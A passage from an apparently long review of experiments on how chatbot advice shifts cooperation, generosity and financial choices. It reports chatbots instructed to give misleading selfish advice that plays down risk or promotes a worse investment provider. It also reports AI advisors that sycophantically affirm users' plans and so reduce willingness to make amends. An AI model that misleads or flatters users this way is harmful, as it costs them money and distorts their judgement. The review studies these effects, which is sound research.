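Møller and colleagues instructed some chatbots to argue for cooperation and others to argue for selfishness in the same game. Most participants made a choice, heard a chatbot's advice and then chose again. This makes the experiment the most direct evidence so far on whether AI can talk people out of cooperating more easily than into it.

### The flood game with six arms

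The 1,283 participants, all from the online platform Prolific, played five rounds of the flood game in 307 groups. To prevent the flood, players in a group had to contribute an average of six tokens each. Everyone received $3 for taking part and could earn up to $2.50 more. Players saw the group's total after each round but not who had contributed what.

Møller and colleagues assigned whole groups to arms, so everyone in a group had the same kind of advisor. Control players made a single choice within 30 seconds. In the other five arms, players made a first choice, encountered an attempt to influence it, and then confirmed or changed it. One of these arms used a short fixed message recommending high contributions. The other four used a chatbot, which players talked to for at least 30 seconds in every round.

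Two of the chatbots were told to raise contributions, and two to lower them. One chatbot in each pair was also given the player's social value orientation, which classifies people as cooperative, individualistic or competitive based on how they would divide money with a stranger. Nobody in this sample was classified as competitive. The personalised cooperative AI was told to talk to cooperative players about duty to the team, and to individualistic players about insuring their own earnings. The personalised selfish AI was told to warn cooperative players that others would exploit them, and to tell individualistic players that every token contributed was money lost.

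| Arm | Groups | Players | Average contribution | Targets met, out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | 241 | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 51 | 207 | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 50 | 217 | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 52 | 199 | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 50 | 206 | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 52 | 213 | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

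The cooperative chatbots raised the average contribution by about 0.3 tokens and the share of targets that groups met from 75% to about 85%. With the selfish chatbots, groups met only 51% of their targets, or 41% if the chatbot was personalised. Personalising the cooperative chatbots helped in the first round but made no difference over the whole game.

The selfish AI reduced its own users' earnings. Players who talked to the personalised version earned 28% less than the control group. If four players each contribute the control average, they put in about 25 tokens, and a fifth player who cares only about money should contribute about 5 to reach 30. Honest advice to a selfish player would therefore often have been to contribute 5 or 6. But the chatbot was told to push for a lower contribution whatever the player had first chosen, and to play down the risk of disaster, so these arms measure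 the effect of misleading advice that appeals to self-interest.

### Which effects lasted

The cooperative chatbots had their largest effect in the first round, and after that Møller and colleagues could no longer clearly distinguish those groups from the control groups. The effect of the selfish chatbots stayed significant throughout. Boredom with the chatbot doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the share of players who wrote to it and the number of messages they exchanged held roughly steady.

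Some of the cooperative effect probably continued after the first round. Groups with the non-personalised cooperative AI met 0.54 more targets per game than control groups. If all of that had come from the first round, the AI would have had to help more than half of the groups meet a first-round target they would otherwise have missed. A smaller effect in later rounds would be hard to detect with about 50 groups per arm.

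The selfish AI talked to players in every round, so the "lasting" effect means that repeated selfish advice kept working. To find out whether a single selfish conversation had a lasting effect, the researchers would have had to stop the chats after the first round and let the groups play on.

The rules of the game may explain much of the rest. Unadvised groups were already close to the equilibrium in which everyone contributes six. If a cooperative chatbot pushes a group above the target, the players can see the surplus and contribute less. One participant who gave 8 saw that the group had reached 31 and reasoned that 7 might still be enough. Players in a group that falls short have no similar reason to contribute more, since a player who expects the others to fall far short does best by giving nothing. In a linear public goods game, the effect of selfish advice might fade instead, because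 contributions tend to fall over the rounds anyway and there would soon be little left to reduce.

### Is selfish persuasion stronger?

Møller and colleagues conclude that prosocial and antisocial persuasion are asymmetric, and they worry that hostile actors could exploit this. Compared with the control group, the selfish chatbots moved contributions two to three times as far as the cooperative ones.

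But the selfish AI also suggested larger changes, typically cutting the contribution by two to three tokens, while the cooperative AI typically suggested adding one. Dividing each arm's difference from the control group by the size of the suggested change gives the following figures.

| Arm | Difference from control | Suggested change | Movement per token suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | +0.32 | about +1 | 0.32 |
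| Cooperative AI, personalised | +0.27 | about +1 | 0.27 |
| Selfish AI | −0.68 | −2 to −3 | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | −0.89 | −2 to −3 | 0.30 to 0.45 |

On this measure, promoting cooperation and promoting selfishness are about equally effective, except perhaps for the personalised selfish AI. This calculation is rough, and Møller and colleagues did not make it. It assumes that a request for three tokens should move people three times as far as a request for one, which may be wrong because a large request can put people off. It also compares suggestions made within a round with differences between groups over a whole game. A proper test would have both chatbots ask for a change of the same size, such as two tokens up or down from the player's first choice.

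The size of the request could itself be part of the danger. The two chatbots had similar instructions apart from the direction, and the selfish one asked for bigger changes without being told how much to ask for. This applies to these two chatbots in this game, but it is weaker evidence for the more worrying claim that people are easier to persuade towards selfishness.

The cooperative AI also had less room to improve results, because the control group already contributed 6.30 tokens on average when the target required 6, and met 3.75 targets out of 5. Cooperative advice could add at most 1.25 targets, while selfish advice could remove up to 3.75. The cooperative chatbots achieved 43% of the possible gain (36% if personalised) and the selfish chatbots caused 32% of the possible loss (46% if personalised), so these figures show no clear asymmetry either. The results for different kinds of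 player also fit the explanation that the cooperative AI had less room to improve results. Only the selfish AI moved cooperative players away from the control group's level, while the personalised cooperative AI significantly raised contributions among individualistic players.

The control group also differed from the chatbot groups in more than the advice, because its players had less time and no second choice. The cooperative and selfish arms had the same procedure, so comparing them avoids this problem. That comparison shows a large effect of 1.00 token without personalisation and 1.16 tokens with it. The control average determines how much of that gap counts as a rise from cooperative advice and how much as a fall from selfish advice. Without personalisation, the midpoint between the two chatbot arms is 6.12 tokens, only 0.18 below the control average. If the extra time and the second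 choice alone lowered contributions by 0.18 tokens, the cooperative and selfish effects would be the same size. With personalisation, they would have to lower contributions by 0.31 tokens.

The fixed-message arm is a partial check, because its players also revised a first choice. They contributed 6.35 tokens, almost the same as the control group. But the message urged them to contribute more, which could have hidden a small drop caused by the procedure. A control group that chatted with an AI about the rules, with no push in either direction, would have shown whether the procedure itself changed contributions.

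Missing players add to the uncertainty. If every group started with five people, the analysis is missing 7% of the control players and between 13% and 23% of the players in the other arms, with the largest share missing from the personalised cooperative AI arm. A difference of a few tenths of a token between arms could be partly due to which players remained.

Møller and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies that they cite as evidence that AI has little or no effect on cooperation. One of these is *Assistant Robots with an Agenda foster Uncooperative Behaviors*, a 2025 conference paper by Joana Brito and colleagues. As its title indicates, the assistants reduced cooperation, so the paper fits better as a second case of an assistant doing harm than as a null result. That alone would not show that the effect is stronger in one direction, because the comparison needs an equally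 forceful attempt to raise cooperation.

### Biased advice in the prisoner's dilemma

Aharon and colleagues tested biased advice from a more even starting point, since the benchmark cooperation rate in their prisoner's dilemma was about 50%. They recruited 500 people in the United States. Before playing a single game against another person, 400 of them had four minutes to talk to GPT-4o, while the other 100 played without a chatbot. The chatbot promoted cooperation to half of the advised participants and defection to the other half. The researchers told half of the participants in each of these two groups about the bias.

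Participants who did not know about the bias behaved partly as the researchers had predicted. Advice to defect clearly lowered cooperation, but advice to cooperate did not clearly raise it. Both kinds of advice changed what participants expected the other player to do. Among participants who knew about the bias, the advice shifted both choices and expectations in the direction the chatbot promoted, although the researchers had predicted no effect.

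Aharon and colleagues presented these results in conference slides in July 2024 and do not appear to have published a paper since, so there are no published cooperation rates to compare with those from the flood game. The difference between the effects of advice to cooperate and advice to defect among uninformed participants may also mean little. With about 100 people per arm and a starting rate near 50%, a difference has to be around 14 percentage points to reach significance. If advice to cooperate had raised the rate by 11 points and advice to defect had lowered it by 15, the results would have looked just as uneven, because only the second change would have reached significance.

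If the difference is real, the quality of the arguments might explain it. In an example on the slides, the cooperative chatbot told a participant that cooperating would maximise their potential earnings. That is false, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. The other chatbot told a participant that defecting was typically beneficial in any scenario, which is true. Anyone who checked the payoff table would have seen that only the second claim was correct. In the flood game, however, the selfish AI was effective even though it had the weaker case.

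### Does disclosure protect people?

Informed participants learned that their own chatbot was biased, that the other player's chatbot had the same bias, and that the other player knew all this too. Someone who knows that both players have just heard the case for cooperation has a reason to expect cooperation, however little they trust the chatbot, and that expectation can be enough for a conditional cooperator to cooperate. The informed participants' behavior therefore doesn't by itself show that people follow biased advice even after a warning. Disclosure may have worked here much as reading the advice aloud did in Chaudhuri and colleagues' public goods game.

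In January 2024, Aharon and colleagues presented an earlier plan for the experiment that would have paired each informed participant with someone who did not know about the bias. That would have removed one part of the shared knowledge, but the informed player could still have expected the chatbot to sway the other player. To isolate the effect of the warning, researchers would need to give an advisor to only one player and tell that player how it is biased.

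A choice that doesn't depend on anyone else's behaviour avoids this difficulty. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested disclosure with an investment decision. Each investor first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investor who puts in x units each time, the final payout is proportional to 0.91(x − 2) with A and to 0.97(x − 6) with B. A is therefore better when x is below about 67 and B is better above that, whatever the market does, so good advice is easy to tell from bad.

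The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, to promote a randomly chosen provider. They introduced it as a neutral advisor in one arm and as the bank's chatbot in another. In the bank arm, they also told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choice. A third arm used human advisors who earned a commission if the investor picked a particular provider. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better provider.

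| Advisor | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Human on commission | 80.1 | 48.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. The chatbot shifted choices strongly in both directions, and more than the human advisors did. Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference.

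This is better evidence on disclosure than the prisoner's dilemma, but the disclosure was vague. It told investors that the bank had an interest in their choice but not which provider it favoured, so they could become more suspicious in general but could not correct for the bias. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, its effect was 29 percentage points, and disclosure could have reduced this by up to about 9 points without the experiment detecting it. Greubel and colleagues also ran the arms one after another on different days, so they did not randomly assign investors to see the disclosure. They cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which chatbots promoted sponsored products. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly weaken the effect in that experiment either.

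The prisoner's dilemma and fund experiments show that a general notice about bias or commercial interest is a poor safeguard. Neither experiment tested the disclosure that seems most useful, which is telling people exactly what their advisor is promoting while changing nothing else.

In the fund experiment, whether good or bad advice had the larger effect depended on how well investors chose without it. Among investors for whom provider B was better, 88% picked it without advice. Good advice from the chatbots raised this only to 93–95%, while bad advice cut it to 48%. Among investors for whom provider A was better, only 28% picked it without advice. Good advice raised this to 74–86%, while bad advice lowered it only to 16–19%. Harmful advice would therefore appear much more powerful than helpful advice in a study of only the first group, and much less powerful in a study of only the second.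 The flood-game groups resemble the first group of investors, since they met three quarters of their targets without advice.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

In the games described so far, more cooperation benefits everyone involved, but in markets it can benefit sellers and harm buyers. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, tested whether algorithmic advice can lead competing sellers to restrain themselves together without communicating. They point to RealPage, a company whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords and allegedly helped them coordinate rent increases.

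The first experiment was a price game with 107 people. In each of ten rounds, three sellers each named a price between 10 and 100. The seller with the lowest price earned that amount, and the others earned nothing. Sellers gain by undercutting each other, so the only equilibrium is for all three to charge 10. The algorithm recommended prices of around 55, either different for each seller or the same for the whole group. Sellers knew whether their advice was individual or shared, but not that it was biased.

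Individual advice raised starting prices from about 31 to 37, though the difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Shared advice did not raise them. Prices then fell by about two units per round in both advised groups, while unadvised sellers stayed at around 33. By the end, sellers advised to charge high prices were charging less than unadvised sellers, partly because a few unadvised sellers kept naming very high prices that earned them nothing. The advice still seemed to discourage sellers from exceeding the recommended price. Those with individual advice did so in 3.6% of cases, compared with the 10.8% expected if they had ignored it.

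In the second experiment, 129 people played a quantity game. Three sellers chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds, and the price was 100 minus their total output. Each unit cost 1 to produce, so a seller who produced q units when total output was Q earned q(99 − Q). In equilibrium, each seller produces 24.75 units and earns about 613. If all three cut back to 16.5 units, each earns about 817, and the price for buyers rises from 25.75 to 50.50. One algorithm calculated each seller's most profitable response to the others' last choices and recommended producing 8.25 units less.

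The effect lasted this time, and sellers with the biased advice finished with lower output and higher profits than sellers in any other arm, although the profit result again depends on a one-sided test. In Rebholz and colleagues' regression, the output of sellers with biased advice fell to about 21.5 units by the last round, while that of unadvised sellers rose to nearly 28. The experiment had only 43 groups across four arms, and the advice came from a formula with some random noise, not from a chatbot that could give arguments for it.

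So the effect of advice to cooperate doesn't always fade. In the price game, a seller who follows it loses the whole sale to anyone who charges slightly less, so people soon learn to stop. In the quantity game, a seller who limits output while others don't loses only part of the profit, so sellers can keep cooperating. The buyers in both games were hypothetical, so no participant lost money when the sellers cooperated. The biased algorithm would count as a success in a test that measured only the sellers' cooperation.

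## Ordinary AI advice compared with human advice and no advice

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that nobody has instructed to promote cooperation or selfishness. Two experiments compared advice from this kind of chatbot with both human advice and no advice, and their results differed. In one, advice made people more prosocial, and human advice had a larger effect than AI advice. In the other, neither kind of advice had a detectable effect.

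### Written advice in three games

Babin and Chauhan published *Chatbot or Humanaut?* in a journal in 2026, two years after the preprint. More than 800 people took part, about a third of them from the United States. They played the stag hunt, the two-player public goods game and the dictator game once each. Some participants played without advice and wrote at least three sentences on each game for a future player. Others played with advice, in one of three arms:

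- Free choice: participants chose between human and chatbot advice.
- Paid choice: participants chose the source and decided whether to buy no advice, one piece for 5 tokens, two for 9 or three for 12.
- Random source: chance decided whether the advice came from a person or a chatbot, and participants could earn 5 tokens by guessing which.

According to Babin and Chauhan, both AI and human advice made players more prosocial, but human advice did more, and players preferred it and were more willing to pay for it. The abstract gives increases of 14% in the probability of choosing Blue (the cooperative option in the stag hunt), 19% in public goods contributions and 8% in dictator giving. As worded, these figures are for human advice, but it is unclear whether the baseline is players without advice or players with AI advice, and whether the increases are in percentage points. If half of the unadvised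 players chose Blue, an increase of 14% could mean a rise to 57% or to 64%.

Only the random-source arm allows a randomised comparison, which is between human and AI advice. In the other two arms, players chose their own source, and in the paid-choice arm they also chose whether to get advice. The players without advice answered a separate survey, which had to come first because they wrote the human advice. The finding that both sources raised prosociality may therefore partly reflect differences between the people who signed up for the two surveys.

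The prices in the paid-choice arm make it a good test of what people want from advice. The cost came off a participant's total earnings, but only one of the three games paid out, so advice costing 5 tokens had to raise expected earnings in its game by 15 tokens to pay for itself. No advice could do that in the dictator game, since a player who only wants money already knows to give nothing. Anyone who bought advice there must have wanted something other than higher earnings, perhaps a sense of what a decent person would give.

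The AI advice was also noncommittal. Babin and Chauhan's appendix reproduces the chatbot texts, apparently two per game. In one of the dictator game texts, the chatbot advises the reader to be generous, to be selfish and to find a middle ground. The stag hunt texts focus on risk, and in one the chatbot suggests Yellow, the safe option, for people who hate losing. One of the public goods texts wrongly describes a Nash equilibrium as all players contributing the same amount. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to contribute nothing, so a reader who believed the text might have contributed out of confusion.

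Babin and Chauhan describe the human advice as more specific and more concerned with norms. So the human texts may have worked better because they recommended something. A chatbot told to commit to one answer might have done as well. With so few AI texts, the result could also depend on which ones the researchers used.

### A live conversation before a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues had participants divide the £97 prize between themselves and the charity. They randomly assigned each person to chat with ChatGPT-5.5 first, chat with another participant first, or decide alone. They told participants truthfully whether their advisor was an AI or a person. The analysis included 572 people, of whom 423 made a donation decision and 149 were human advisors.

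| Arm | People deciding | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 144 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human advice | 150 | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No advice | 129 | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences between the arms is significant. People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than people without advice, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. This is fairly good evidence that the AI did not make people much more generous, but much weaker evidence that it did not reduce giving, because a fall of a third would also fit the data. Maier and colleagues also found only weak evidence of no difference between AI advice and no advice in their Bayesian analysis. The data favoured "no effect" by 2.4 to 1, compared with more than 5 to 1 for each of the other two comparisons.

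The comparison with the unadvised group has a further weakness, because people in both advice arms stated a non-binding first amount before the chat, while the unadvised group made only a final decision. The AI and human arms followed the same procedure, so comparing them avoids this problem. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between those arms either, even after adjusting for the first amounts to make the test more sensitive (p = 0.198).

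Participants rated the AI much higher than the human advisors on seven-point scales of trustworthiness (5.64 against 4.35) and rationality (5.82 against 4.45). They also found its advice more convincing and of higher quality. The human advisors were a weak comparison, though, because they were other participants randomly assigned to the role, and they wrote 65 words per conversation on average, against the AI's 525. The AI more often gave facts about the charity, named a split it favoured and justified its recommendation, but the extra information and argument did not visibly raise donations.

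### Why a trusted advisor may change nothing

One possible reason is that the AI mostly agreed with people. Maier and colleagues used a language model to classify how each advisor responded to the user's plan, following a method from earlier research on sycophancy. The AI affirmed the plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Human advisors openly challenged the plan in 3% of conversations, and the AI never did. The 40-percentage-point difference in affirmation is large, though the length of the AI's advice may account for some of it. The 87% includes implicit affirmation, such as building advice on the user's plan, and the AI had more opportunities for this because it wrote eight times as many words.

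Users can trust an advisor and rate the advice highly without changing their donations if the advisor suggests the amount they already planned to give. In the two advice arms, the first amount accounted for about 69% of the variation in final amounts, judging by the published test statistics. This is consistent with advisors endorsing people's plans, but also with people ignoring their advisors.

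The suggested amounts fit this explanation less well. The AI named an amount in 64% of its conversations, and the average suggestion was £36.7, about £11 more than people in that arm finally gave on average. Perhaps it named amounts mainly to people who already planned to give more, or it encouraged people to give more and they declined. Comparing each suggestion with the same user's first amount would distinguish between the two.

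When Maier and colleagues asked the AI directly how to divide the prize, without a user to advise, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials, both as the participant and as the advisor. In conversation, its average suggestion was £60 lower and almost identical to the human advisors' average of £35.9. Maier and colleagues conclude that the AI accommodated the people it was talking to. The instructions to both kinds of advisor also included an example in which someone called Alice keeps £50 and donates £47, and this near-even split may also have influenced both the human advisors and the AI.

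Whatever the cause, a researcher who had only questioned the model in isolation would have predicted that it would advise people to give everything away. To find out what an AI advises, researchers have to record its conversations with people who have their own money at stake.

### How far the two experiments disagree

The designs differ in several ways at once.

| | *Chatbot or Humanaut?* | Maier and colleagues |
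|---|---|---|
| Form of advice | Fixed text | Live chat |
| Who gains from generosity | Another participant | A charity |
| Choice of source | Participant's choice in two arms, chance in one | Chance |
| AI model | 2024 or earlier | ChatGPT-5.5 |
| People without advice | Separate survey | Randomly assigned arm |

Of Babin and Chauhan's games, only the dictator game closely resembles the donation, so I compare the 8% increase in dictator giving with Maier and colleagues' result. If it means 8% more than people give without advice, the equivalent in Maier and colleagues' experiment is £2.40. Their interval for human advice against no advice runs from about £8 less to £4 more, so they could easily have missed an increase of that size, and the two experiments do not conflict about human advice. If the 8% means eight percentage points of the endowment, the equivalent is £7.80, which their data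 rule out.

The larger figures come from the stag hunt and the public goods game, where advice can also work by changing what players expect of a partner. Babin and Chauhan told advised players that their counterparts were answering the same questions, so those who read encouraging advice had some reason to think their partners had received advice too. A charity makes no choice, so advice about other players cannot make a donation safer or more profitable. The lack of an effect on donations is therefore weak evidence about advice in games with a partner.

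Conversation may also reduce the average effect. A fixed text gives every reader the same encouragement, but in a live chat, an agreeable AI can encourage a generous user to give and reassure a less generous one that keeping the money is reasonable. These opposing influences may cancel out.

Newer models alone probably don't explain the difference. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended a specific amount in most conversations, while the older texts avoided a recommendation, so the newer advice should have had more influence, unless newer models also tend to agree more with the user. Sample size is not a clear explanation either. Babin and Chauhan had more participants but divided them among more arms, and three games give more chances for a false positive.

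The registered trial *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games* could clear up part of this. Everyone first plays a dictator game, a trust game and a public goods game without AI. Participants then repeat the games, with some randomly given access to AI help. The same people therefore make choices in games with and without a strategic partner. Because the trial has no human advisors, it cannot show whether any effect is specific to AI.

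### Sycophancy and willingness to make amends

Unlike the donation experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that agreeable advice made people less prosocial. Participants who received advice about a conflict with another person from a sycophantic AI were significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who received it from a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its responses higher and were more likely to say they would use it again.

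An exploratory analysis suggests how this happens. The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to raise that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues infer that it may narrow users' attention to their own side of the story.

The different comparison groups could explain why Cheng and colleagues found an effect and Maier and colleagues did not. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one that was more likely to bring up the other side. Their result could mean that the sycophantic AI made people less willing to apologise, that the other AI made them more willing, or both. Maier and colleagues compared an AI that nearly always agreed with no advice at all. If an AI endorses whatever users already intend, they should behave much like people who never consulted it. A third group, with an AI instructed to question the user's first amount, might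 have produced a difference in donations too.

People in a conflict also tend to start out believing they were mostly in the right, so affirming that belief pushes nearly all of them away from making amends. Plans for donating a prize range from giving nothing to giving all of it, so affirming them doesn't push everyone in the same direction. Agreement can also change what a user believes about a quarrel, because whether to apologise depends on who was at fault, and the AI's verdict seems relevant to that. How much of a prize to donate depends mainly on what the user values.

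The two approaches also differ in that one measures intentions and the other a paid choice. People lose nothing by saying they are unwilling to apologise. They would make the actual apology later, perhaps when they next meet the other person and may be swayed by a wish to restore the friendship as well as by what the chatbot wrote. The donation decision was binding if the participant won the lottery, though the expected stake was small. The drop in stated willingness therefore shows that agreeable AI changes how people see a conflict right after the conversation, but only a follow-up on actual apologies would show how much of the change lasts. An experiment could combine the two approaches by randomly assigning people a sycophantic or non-sycophantic advisor before a paid choice that affects someone else.

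In both experiments, affirmation was associated with greater trust. Among people advised by the AI in the donation experiment, those who saw it as more sycophantic rated it as more trustworthy (a weak correlation of 0.22) and less manipulative (−0.41). The same was true of human advisors. These are only correlations, but they fit Cheng and colleagues' randomised result on trust. Maier and colleagues also strengthen the case that AI is more sycophantic than people. They point out that Cheng and colleagues took most of their human comparison from Reddit, a discussion site where people like to argue, and they found a large gap even between AI and people in an identical chat.

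### Preferring a source and following its advice

People's preferences between AI and human advice poorly predict which one influences them. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, tested this in two investment experiments with Andreas Kappes at City, University of London. Participants played for real money, with 138 people playing 32 rounds in the first experiment and 578 playing 26 rounds in the second. In each round a participant chose an investment, saw advice from an AI or a person, and could then revise the choice.

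Participants in the first experiment slightly preferred human advice, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Yet they moved about 43% of the way towards the advice on average, with no significant difference between the sources. The second experiment replicated these results. However, Musso (2024) notes in a later conference abstract that people with strong preferences made more use of advice from the source they favoured. People's stated intentions for using the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference for an advisor did.

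*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found, in three paid experiments with 1,176 people, that participants followed investment recommendations more often, and were more satisfied with them, when they came from ChatGPT rather than a financial professional. But when participants could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. The AI's advantage shrank when participants saw interim investment results, apparently because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation.

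A student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), used a simplified trust game, which is closer to cooperation. Participants received advice from ChatGPT in half the trials and from another participant in the rest. The source made no significant difference to how often they took the advice, with or without time pressure.

| Experiment | Preferred source | More influential source |
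|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot or Humanaut?* | Human | Human |
| Maier and colleagues | AI, rated after the chat | No detectable difference |
| Musso | Human, slightly | No detectable difference |
| *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* | Human when choosing, AI after use | AI |

Whether people prefer human or AI advice depends largely on when they are asked. People who choose an advisor before seeing any advice tend to pick a human, while people who have just read the advice tend to rate the AI higher. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* reports both reactions and suggests that people are unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations. A survey that asks people whose advice they would rather have therefore measures something different from a rating after a conversation, and neither measures how much the advice influences them.

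The comparison also depends on which humans give the advice. The human advisers were recent players in Babin and Chauhan's experiment, casual strangers in the donation experiment, and financial professionals in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, they were paid on commission, and a chatbot instructed to promote one provider still moved choices more than they did. So far, no general claim that AI advice is stronger or weaker than human advice holds across all these comparisons.

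The investment results do not easily apply to decisions about sharing. An investor may reasonably think the advisor knows something useful about the options, so moving 43% of the way towards the advice is a sensible compromise between two opinions. A person deciding how much of a windfall to donate has less to learn, since the advisor knows no more than they do about how much they care about the charity. Advice on trusting a stranger falls in between, because an advisor may know how often receivers return money but cannot tell the sender how much they should care about the stranger's earnings.

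## Finding out why advice changed a choice

If people randomly assigned to consult a chatbot contribute less to a shared fund than people who aren't, researchers can conclude that the advice lowered contributions, but they can't tell why. Advised players may expect the others to contribute less, understand the payoffs better, or care less about the group. They may have come to think that keeping the money is acceptable, or have found an excuse for doing something they still think is wrong. A chatbot that accurately warns users about free riders could produce the same average contribution as one that makes them indifferent to other people, so researchers need further measurements to tell the two apart.

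### What people expect of others

The simplest check is to ask participants what they expect others to do and pay them for accurate guesses. In Aharon and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, biased advice shifted these expectations as well as choices, so the change in expectations is a plausible explanation for the change in choices.

The payment rule determines which guess a player should report. Suppose a player thinks each of the others has a 60% chance of contributing nothing and a 40% chance of contributing 20 tokens. If the experimenter pays for naming the most common choice, the player should answer 0. If the payment falls with the square of the error, the player should answer 8, the average. The expected squared error is the variance of the others' contributions plus (guess − average)², so it is smallest when the guess equals the average. In a linear public goods game, the average is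 usually the more useful answer, because it determines how much the others add to the fund.

Participants who earn money from both the guess and the game can also hedge, for instance by contributing a lot while guessing that others will contribute little. Paying for only one of the two, drawn at random, removes the reason to hedge.

### The contribution table

A lower expectation matters only to someone whose contribution depends on what others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr measured this dependence directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). In their study, 44 first-year students in Zurich played a public goods game once in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and the marginal per-capita return was 0.4.

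Every student chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens. Kovacs and colleagues later used the same kind of question. A die picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the ordinary contributions counted for the other three. If those three had contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6, and the chosen student contributed the amount they had entered for an average of 6.

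Any entry could therefore cost real money, so students had a reason to take them all seriously. Each entry also specifies what the others contribute, so the student's guess about their contributions doesn't affect it. A purely selfish player enters 0 throughout, as 13 of the 44 did. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, though they usually entered no more than the others' average and often less. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them, and three fitted none of these patterns.

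The sample is too small to estimate these shares precisely. But when students filled in a second, hypothetical table after the experiment, their answers were almost identical to their first. If their answers had been less stable, a difference between the tables of advised and unadvised people would be hard to interpret.

### Separating beliefs from willingness

Researchers can combine the table with the guess to divide the effect of advice into two parts. Let f₀(b) be what a person would contribute without advice if the others contributed b on average, and f₁(b) what the same person would contribute after advice. Let b₀ and b₁ be what the person expects without and with advice. Then

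f₁(b₁) − f₀(b₀) = [f₁(b₁) − f₀(b₁)] + [f₀(b₁) − f₀(b₀)]

The first bracket is the schedule shift, the change in how much the person would contribute for a given contribution by others. The second is the belief shift, the change in the person's contribution that comes from expecting others to contribute a different amount.

In an invented example, a player without advice expects the others to contribute 10 tokens on average, and she contributes 60% of that amount. After talking to a chatbot, she expects them to contribute only 5 tokens on average, and she contributes 40% of that.

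| | Expects 10 | Expects 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule without advice** | 6 | 3 |
| **Schedule after advice** | 4 | 2 |

Her contribution falls from 6 to 2, and how much of the fall is due to lower expectations depends on whether the belief or the schedule is changed first. If the belief is changed first, the belief shift is 3 − 6 = −3 and the schedule shift is 2 − 3 = −1, so lower expectations would explain three quarters of the fall. If the schedule is changed first, the schedule shift is 4 − 6 = −2 and the belief shift is 2 − 4 = −2, so they would explain half. Neither order is more correct, so a researcher should report both.

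In a real experiment, researchers also cannot observe what an advised person would have entered without advice, and using group averages instead can mislead. Suppose everyone expects others to contribute 10 tokens, and half the participants never contribute while the other half match whatever they expect. If advice lowers the guess to 6 among the free riders only, no contribution changes. But the average table is half of what others contribute, and the average guess falls from 10 to 8, so the calculation predicts a fall in contributions from 5 tokens to 4. Researchers can avoid this error by collecting each person's table and guess before and after the advice, and by having an unadvised group also answer twice.

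Even then, the table doesn't fully predict what people do, since the students who entered 0 throughout still made ordinary contributions of 2 tokens on average.

The larger problem is that random assignment does not establish that a changed guess caused a changed contribution. A participant who has decided to keep the tokens may justify it by saying that others will keep theirs, and paying a few cents for accuracy may not prevent this. Because chance decides who receives advice, a difference between the two arms' average guesses or average tables is an effect of the advice, but a difference in the tables could come from a changed norm, an excuse, less concern for others or a better grasp of the payoffs.

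To fix this, an experimenter has to randomise expectations separately from advice. For example, the experimenter could show each participant the true average contribution of either a generous or a selfish earlier group, chosen at random, and give advice to half the participants in each condition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants who see the generous group expect 5 tokens more than those who see the selfish one, and contribute 2 tokens more. Each extra token they expect then raises their contribution by 0.4 tokens. If advice lowers expectations by 3 tokens, it lowers contributions by about 1.2 tokens through expectations. This still assumes that the information affects contributions only through expectations, but seeing a generous group might also make participants think they ought to be generous.

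### Paying people to report a norm

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), introduced a way to measure what people jointly regard as appropriate. They had 199 people read a description of a dictator game and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of one randomly drawn action matched the most common rating in their session. This gave them a financial reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate, even if they disagreed.

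Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the game with identical final payoffs. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take. The table shows average ratings, converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Standard | Bully |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
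| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
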